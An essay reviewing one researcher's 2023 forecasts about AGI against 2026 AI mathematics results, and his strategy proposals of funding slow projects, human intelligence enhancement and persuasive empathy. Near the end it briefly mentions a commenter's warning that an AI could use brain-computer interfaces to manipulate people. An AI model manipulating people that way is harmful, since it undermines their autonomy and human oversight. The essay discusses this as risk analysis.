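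Both remarks are now out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files passed his checks, including a check with a second, independently written checker.

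Benson-Tilsen had allowed for results like this. In an earlier exchange, he predicted that AI would do "very impressive things" on highly "algebraic" problems, roughly those you can solve by working through steps with concepts you already have. He added that he could easily misjudge how algebraic a given problem was. Almost no single proof by an AI could therefore refute his view, since he can always say that the problem was more algebraic than it looked.

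The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes that reply harder to defend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that people could previously wonder whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, but that this was the problem most often named in advance as a warning sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him and notes that forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a proof around 2035. A reader who was confident that the problem required general intelligence should now be fairly confident that Claude has some. Benson-Tilsen had not named the problem, so he is less open than most to a charge of inconsistency if he makes the missing update.

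His 2023 claim that developers optimized models for tasks that were both short and easy to score has held up poorly, though. The Riemann proof was easy to score but not short, since the timeline in Alpöge's announcement runs from 6 October to 16 November.

### New concepts

Benson-Tilsen's first test asks for concepts, and a correct proof may contain no new ones. The best candidate so far comes from Erdős problem #1196. A set of whole numbers is called primitive if no member divides another, and in 1966 Paul Erdős and two colleagues made a conjecture about primitive sets of large numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof in an autonomous run. According to Jared Lichtman, a number theorist who had worked on the problem for years, everyone since Erdős's paper of 1935 had begun by translating such questions into probability. The model skipped this step and used the von Mangoldt function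 Λ(q), which equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise. Added up over the divisors of any number n, its values give

Σ Λ(q) = log n

For n = 12, the divisors that count are 2, 4 and 3, and log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12. Dividing each term by log n gives probabilities that add up to 1. Lichtman, Terence Tao and others used such weights to define random paths through the whole numbers. If each number on a path divides the one before it, the path can contain at most one member of a primitive set, which limits the set's size, suitably measured.

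They then used the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and to find a short proof of a theorem that had taken Lichtman four years to prove. Lichtman compared the model's idea to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of their aesthetics and conventions. Tao said it had brought out a tighter connection between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit, though he saw hints of it in earlier work.

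So a model introduced an idea that experts found interesting and put to use. The idea's parts were old, as they are in many human ideas. Benson-Tilsen had already conceded, after a conversation with a reader named Jude Stiel, that models might show some "impoverished / partial" originary concept formation, and this example fits that concession. He said he would still be surprised if models produced many concepts as useful as those people produce. When a reader judged that models had so far come up with "a couple, probably", Benson-Tilsen asked for the best example.

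The Riemann proof may contain more. Alpöge says he chose the direction, combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem about polynomials. That argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed a chain of about √X steps for a sum over numbers up to X, with each step standing in for one unit of multiplicity. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

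Nobody knows yet whether it is a concept that others will use. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof, a working draft, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. People will have to understand the argument first, and a shorter Lean version released on 25 November should help.

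Two other results are hard to score for now. *How much has discovery accelerated?* records that earlier in 2026 Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample, in three or more dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one set of polynomials can undo another. Finding a counterexample may or may not take a new concept. On 4 December, OpenAI released papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Nobody has had time to build on that result.

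Before November, observers mostly saw AI applying known techniques to new problems. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, wrote in May that AI systems were "still mostly rehashing" methods from the literature. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) classified most of the AI results as counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. After the Riemann proof, the mathematician Kit Yates called it a possible "Move 37" for mathematics, referring to the AlphaGo program's move that astonished Go players in 2016 (Yates 2026). His comparison fits the surprise better than it fits Benson-Tilsen's test, which requires many concepts rather than one brilliant move.

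The reader's three-year test was stricter about adoption. The reader predicted that by July 2026 no model would have produced a new, useful concept that, for example, more than 10% of people in some field used, or that appeared in a widely cited paper. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, apart from "lame edge cases" in which a model helped somewhat. Only a handful of people have used the Erdős method, far fewer than a tenth of number theorists. The citation standard is looser, since people may cite a result because an AI found it, whether or not they use the idea. Benson-Tilsen's own bar was a model that made concepts as good as a human scientist's, about as often, in a field that needed them, and nothing on the public record comes close to that rate.

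When a reader asked whether AI solutions to two earlier Erdős problems, #205 and #1051, had changed his mind, Benson-Tilsen answered "Very little / hard to evaluate". He said it would be surprising and alarming if mathematicians began taking many concepts from the models' reasoning and using them in further theory. Lichtman and Tao have done this with one such concept.

### Science done alone

His second test is unclear about how much help a model may have. Alpöge steered Claude toward the Riemann proof, so that result doesn't qualify. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a better case. In August, a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to it. Claude failed, but improved a longstanding bound on the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that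 satisfy the hypothesis. Since the model chose its own route to a result that experts had wanted, this looks like insightful work done largely alone. But people had chosen the problem, and *How much has discovery accelerated?* warns that expertise can also enter through training and through checking the results.

Outside mathematics, the record is mixed. The same survey found that people were discovering software security flaws much faster in 2026. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. But the survey found no clear acceleration in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, although AI had contributed records to two of them. Most science is harder to track because no single number measures the quality of a physicist's or biologist's work, so their peers have to judge it.

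This only partly supports what Benson-Tilsen said about scoring. A proof checker shows exactly when a model has succeeded, and most of science has nothing comparable. But the speed of an algorithm is also easy to measure, so easy scoring can't be the whole explanation unless AI companies are keeping their best improvements secret, a possibility described as plausible in the survey.

### Learning from less data

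The third test is the most precise, but its figure of 300 times less data was a compromise. Benson-Tilsen first considered 1,000 or 10,000, and lowered the number because people were asking for the least impressive thing that AI wouldn't do. His underlying doubt is whether a model could match the leading ones after reading ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by age 40.

These are very different tests. Suppose a leading model trains on 15 trillion words, and a well-read 40-year-old has read 2,000 books of 100,000 words each, or 200 million words. A 300-fold cut would leave 50 billion words, which is what 250 such people have read. Matching the reading of ten such people would require a 7,500-fold cut. A model could therefore pass the test as stated and still fall far short of what he had in mind.

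He also ruled out training a small model on the internal activity of a large one and reporting that it needed little data, because the large model had already done the learning. In a later exchange he said that a 20-fold reduction in training data wouldn't surprise him much, since training sets contain a lot of junk and algorithms improve. BabyLM used a human-scale amount of data but reached only GPT-2's level, so it doesn't pass either.

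Even a clear pass or failure wouldn't settle how close AGI is for Benson-Tilsen, who has said that he doesn't lean heavily on sample efficiency. A model that performed like GPT-4 after reading ten times as much as a well-read adult would confuse him and scare him somewhat, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that AGI was close. He also said that needing a lot of data doesn't strongly imply that AGI is far away.

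## What the post says people should work on

Benson-Tilsen's strategic advice in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* starts from the view that alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend, is very hard. He thinks nobody has good reason to believe that any current idea would produce an aligned AGI, or even one that lets people correct it. If AGI comes within five years, he expects that researchers won't have solved alignment and that everyone will die.

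He adds that this only affects where effort can do some good, and doesn't make early AGI less likely. Many people have no way to help if AGI comes in five years, and he would rather they worked on what helps in 20 or 50 years than agonized about it. He also wants most alignment researchers to be open to lines of thought that probably won't produce results for 20 years.

The post asserts that alignment is hard without arguing for it. In a later thread, Benson-Tilsen argued that it is hard partly because a very capable mind keeps making discoveries that change how it thinks, including parts its designers took to be fixed. He said few features survive this unless something in the mind maintains them, so designers who want an AI never to kill people must know what kind of feature lasts. A reader replied that people could stay in charge of how an AGI revises its goals. The post's advice on what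 to work on depends heavily on who is right. Anyone who gives current methods even a 20% chance of aligning an AGI built in 2028 has a strong reason to spend the next two years improving them.

### The portfolio argument

Benson-Tilsen also argues for slow projects even if AGI is probably coming soon. Suppose everyone agrees on a correct forecast, and each funder uses it to rank projects and pays for the top few. Those are projects that help if AGI comes within ten years, so a project that helps in 30 years but not in 10 gets no funding.

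An example with invented numbers shows how much harm this can do. In it, there is a 70% chance of AGI within ten years, and ten funders have $10 million each. Fast work helps only if AGI comes within ten years, and slow work helps only if it comes later. If either kind of work helps, the first $10 million spent on it cuts the chance of catastrophe by 4 percentage points, and each further $10 million cuts it by half as much as the $10 million before.

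A funder who ignores the others expects 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 points from fast work and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 from slow work, so chooses fast work. If all ten do this, they cut the risk by about 5.6 points, and the tenth grant contributes less than a hundredth of a point. Moving that grant to slow work would raise the total to 6.8. The best split is six grants for fast work and four for slow, which gives 7.8.

The funders in the example make the mistake of judging each project as if nobody else were paying for anything, but none of them is wrong about AGI. The example also depends on diminishing returns. If the tenth grant for fast work did as much good as the first, all ten funders would be right to choose it.

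It is harder to say whether real funders behave this way. Benson-Tilsen told a reader that when he proposes plans lasting decades, nearly everyone declines because they expect AGI within ten years. He also had the impression that many people had recently dropped such plans for ones lasting 3–10 years. A commenter in another EA Forum discussion had nearly the opposite complaint, that much research on AI problems other than alignment assumes long timelines and would come too late if AGI were near. Neither gave figures, and both could be right about different fields.

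Funders in the EA movement routinely ask whether a cause is neglected, which should protect them from the simplest form of the mistake. But they can only fund projects that somebody proposes. Benson-Tilsen thinks people don't develop slow projects because they don't expect to get funding. Funders then see no good proposals, and this doesn't bother them much because they expect AGI soon.

### Deference

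The consensus may also be wrong, and Benson-Tilsen worries that people wouldn't notice. He thinks many of them defer strongly to others about when AGI will come, which for him includes picking up a belief from other people's actions and mood. In his 2022 essay *Dangers of deference*, he argued that people who adopt an opinion this way don't get the detailed reasoning behind it, so they can't act on it effectively or revise it correctly when new evidence arrives. For example, someone who has adopted the view that AGI will come by 2030 may not know whether a disappointing new model should change the date.

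Benson-Tilsen doesn't think people can avoid deferring to others. In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, he suggested picking one important question each month or year to start becoming an expert on, and deferring on the rest for now. The dangers he listed include correlated failures, in which many people make the same mistake at once, and a false impression that a question is settled.

He also suspects that people confuse the belief that AGI is coming soon with a commitment to work together against the danger. If so, someone who questions the date may seem to be abandoning the cause, which would discourage disagreement that could correct a mistaken consensus.

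### Making people smarter

Benson-Tilsen endorses the usual activities: doing alignment research, stopping research that makes AI more capable, and explaining the danger. He adds two more projects, the first of which is human intelligence enhancement. He claims that producing enhanced people a year sooner is almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year.

He says this depends on alignment being too hard for people to solve in time as they are now, but something enhanced people could solve. In that case, humanity survives if enhanced people solve alignment before AGI arrives, and solving it a year earlier adds as much time between the two as delaying AGI by a year.

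The claim fails if today's researchers can solve alignment, or if even enhanced people can't. It also assumes that changing E doesn't change A, but smarter people might build AGI sooner. Several people raised this worry with Benson-Tilsen after he began working on enhancement. He argued that enhancement lowers the risk in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, and collected reasons it might raise the risk in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. In *New cause area* he wrote that he thinks enhancement helps but isn't sure.

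In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he set the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach. There is about a 1% chance that one such person is alive today. On an IQ scale, seven standard deviations would be 105 points. By comparison, Mother Jones (2026) cites a 2019 calculation that parents who choose among five embryos could expect an average gain of 2.5 points.

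### The Berkeley Genomics Project

Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024 to speed up the technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. On Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, he wrote in early 2025 that he had no funding and was "just burning through my meager personal savings". According to the project's Manifund page, IQ is far from everything that matters about thinking, but raising it is feasible and a way to get many more people capable of groundbreaking insights.

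In June 2025 the project held a three-day meeting in Berkeley for about 100 people, including scientists, investors and prospective parents. Donors have since given it enough to keep going. Benson-Tilsen's appeal, *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, describes a "largely unproven" team of two, neither of them a trained biologist or geneticist. They have published articles and a book on methods, recorded talks and connected people in the field. Their plans include papers on choosing among individual chromosomes and a body to check companies' genetic predictions. Regulation holds the field back considerably, but they don't plan to do much about it directly.

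The law is a serious obstacle. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that for about a decade Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with gene-edited embryos, which effectively makes it illegal to start a pregnancy with one. According to Mother Jones, every developed country prohibits or tightly restricts editing the genes of embryos.

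The companies closest to his aim have struggled. Bootstrap Bio, which openly wanted to raise intelligence, ran out of money and shut down. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One of them, Cathy Tie, started a new company, Origin Genomics, which in September was still testing its gene repair technology in cells (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Another startup, Preventive, launched in 2025 with $30 million. Tie's companies and Preventive have presented their goal as preventing disease.

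Embryo editing tools are improving. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) covers work in June with base editing, which rewrites single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. But editing can change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and doctors can safely remove only a few cells to check. Intelligence is also much harder to target than a disease with a single known cause, because it depends on a great many genes and on upbringing. Progress in repairing one faulty gene is therefore little help in predicting when anyone could produce a gain of seven standard deviations.

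### Whether there is time

In 2025, three genetics societies estimated that the research needed to understand the risks of editing would "take much more than a decade", Undark reports. Some people in the field expect to be ready much sooner, at least for particular diseases. Once born, a child needs 20 years or more to become a researcher. If the first strongly enhanced children were born in 2036 and began useful work at 22, they would begin in 2058.

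Benson-Tilsen's 2023 midpoints imply about an 80% chance of no AGI by 2050 and a little over 70% by 2058. He gave Mother Jones the same odds for 2050 in 2026. Demski's forecast of a 60% chance of AGI by 2030 leaves at most a 40% chance of no AGI by either date. Moving from Benson-Tilsen's forecast to Demski's would therefore cut the plan's chance of being in time roughly in half, or by more if much of the remaining chance of AGI fell between 2030 and when the children grew up. Even after such a large drop, the plan could still be worth funding if its payoff were large enough.

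In *New cause area*, he argued that even if the median date for AGI is less than 15 years away, having enhanced people ready in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by roughly a percentage point. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant and the median is 15 years, there is about a 16% chance of no AGI after 40 years and a 10% chance after 50, so the ten years gained would matter in about 6% of cases. For his estimate to hold, enhanced people would have to prevent disaster in about one in six of those cases. That fraction isn't absurd, but it is hard to see what evidence could support it.

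He also wrote there that on short timelines the top priority is to pause or slow AI development, and that humanity would still need a way out in the long run. A pause would give enhanced children time to grow up. As possible precedents, he once listed technologies that countries had banned before using them, such as blinding laser weapons and nuclear missiles in orbit. Readers objected that armies had little use for some of them. He replied that he wasn't claiming a ban on AGI would be easy or very similar to those bans, and that a serious review might find no real precedent.

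Other people accept that AGI might take decades but still want most effort to go into preparing for it to arrive in the next few years. One EA Forum commenter, who put 50% on fully automated AI research within five years, argued that this work has more leverage. The commenter's reasons were that people can aim their work better when the world has changed less, and that an earlier AGI is more dangerous, so there is more risk to remove. The commenter also thought that work for short timelines usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work for long timelines is less useful if AGI comes early. Enhancement is an example of work that needs long timelines, since a genius who is only ten years old in 2040 can't help with AGI that year.

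Benson-Tilsen's premise that early AGI means certain death implies that people have less leverage if AGI comes early. More danger gives people more leverage only if they can do something about it, and he thinks they can't if AGI comes within five years. His premise is much less persuasive for AGI in 10 or 15 years, and the post doesn't claim that those cases are hopeless.

### Confrontation-worthy empathy

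His other proposal is a skill he calls "confrontation-worthy empathy". He suspects that someone could understand an AI researcher deeply and precisely enough to tell them, in effect, that everyone will die if their project succeeds, and that the researcher would be able to take it in.

He thinks this is rare because it requires abilities that conflict. The speaker must oppose the listener as forcefully as possible, on behalf of everyone whose life is at stake, yet leave the listener free to reflect without feeling threatened. The speaker also needs sound technical arguments, the patience to stay with someone through painful thoughts, and enough social skill to get the listener to hear them out. A failed attempt could also do lasting harm by making the listener harder to persuade.

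Therapists practice related skills, as do people who do Circling, a group exercise in paying close attention to one another. Benson-Tilsen has substantial experience with Circlers and thinks they don't challenge themselves enough. Mathematicians lose interest in a type of question once they can answer it and move on to harder ones, so they eventually encounter every basic difficulty. He sees no comparable habit among people who practice empathy.

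One reader objected that anybody who says "everyone will die" has already failed at empathy by ignoring how the listener expects people to talk about uncertain matters. The reader also thought current knowledge couldn't justify the claim. Benson-Tilsen replied that he meant a level of empathy at which such a phrase becomes usable, and that it might not be the best phrase or a good one to start with. He would first make clear that he was reporting his own view and didn't assume the listener shared it. The reader thought this was a good step but not enough for machine learning researchers, who find it jarring to hear very confident claims about their field that they strongly disagree with.

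The reply defends the idea by defining the skill as whatever would make the message work, which leaves open whether anyone can learn it. He later offered a video as a "solid partial example".

Another commenter agreed that the skill was possible but thought it very hard to use on even one person. The commenter also pointed out that persuading most researchers might not be enough, because a small group of holdouts with the means could still build AGI unless everyone else was willing and able to stop them. This objection is weaker if Benson-Tilsen is right that AGI depends on a few great thinkers, because changing a few minds could then delay it a lot. If money and computing power are enough, holdouts could still build it with the support of a rich backer.

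### What else belongs on the list

A reader who liked the arguments about timelines complained that both proposals were ways to improve civilization in general. They might well reduce the risk from AI, but the reader wanted advocates to argue for them on their broad merits instead of forcing them into a plan for alignment. The reader suggested that alignment researchers use a longer timeline to explore less standard work, such as the theory of what an agent is. The criticism is fair up to a point. Enhancement would produce people who might find an alignment plan, and empathy would allow more time, but neither is a method for aligning an AGI.

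Roman Leventov, commenting on the EA Forum copy of *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, listed slow projects that Benson-Tilsen had left out. They included better ways for groups to make decisions, social networks that reduce polarization, economic mechanisms that compensate for markets' blind spots, and a less centralized internet. Leventov also suggested brain-computer interfaces, but warned that an AI could use them to manipulate people. Benson-Tilsen called his own two proposals "key interventions" and didn't offer a complete list. His portfolio argument is a reason to consider Leventov's projects seriously, since the first money spent on a good neglected project may do more than another grant to a crowded field.
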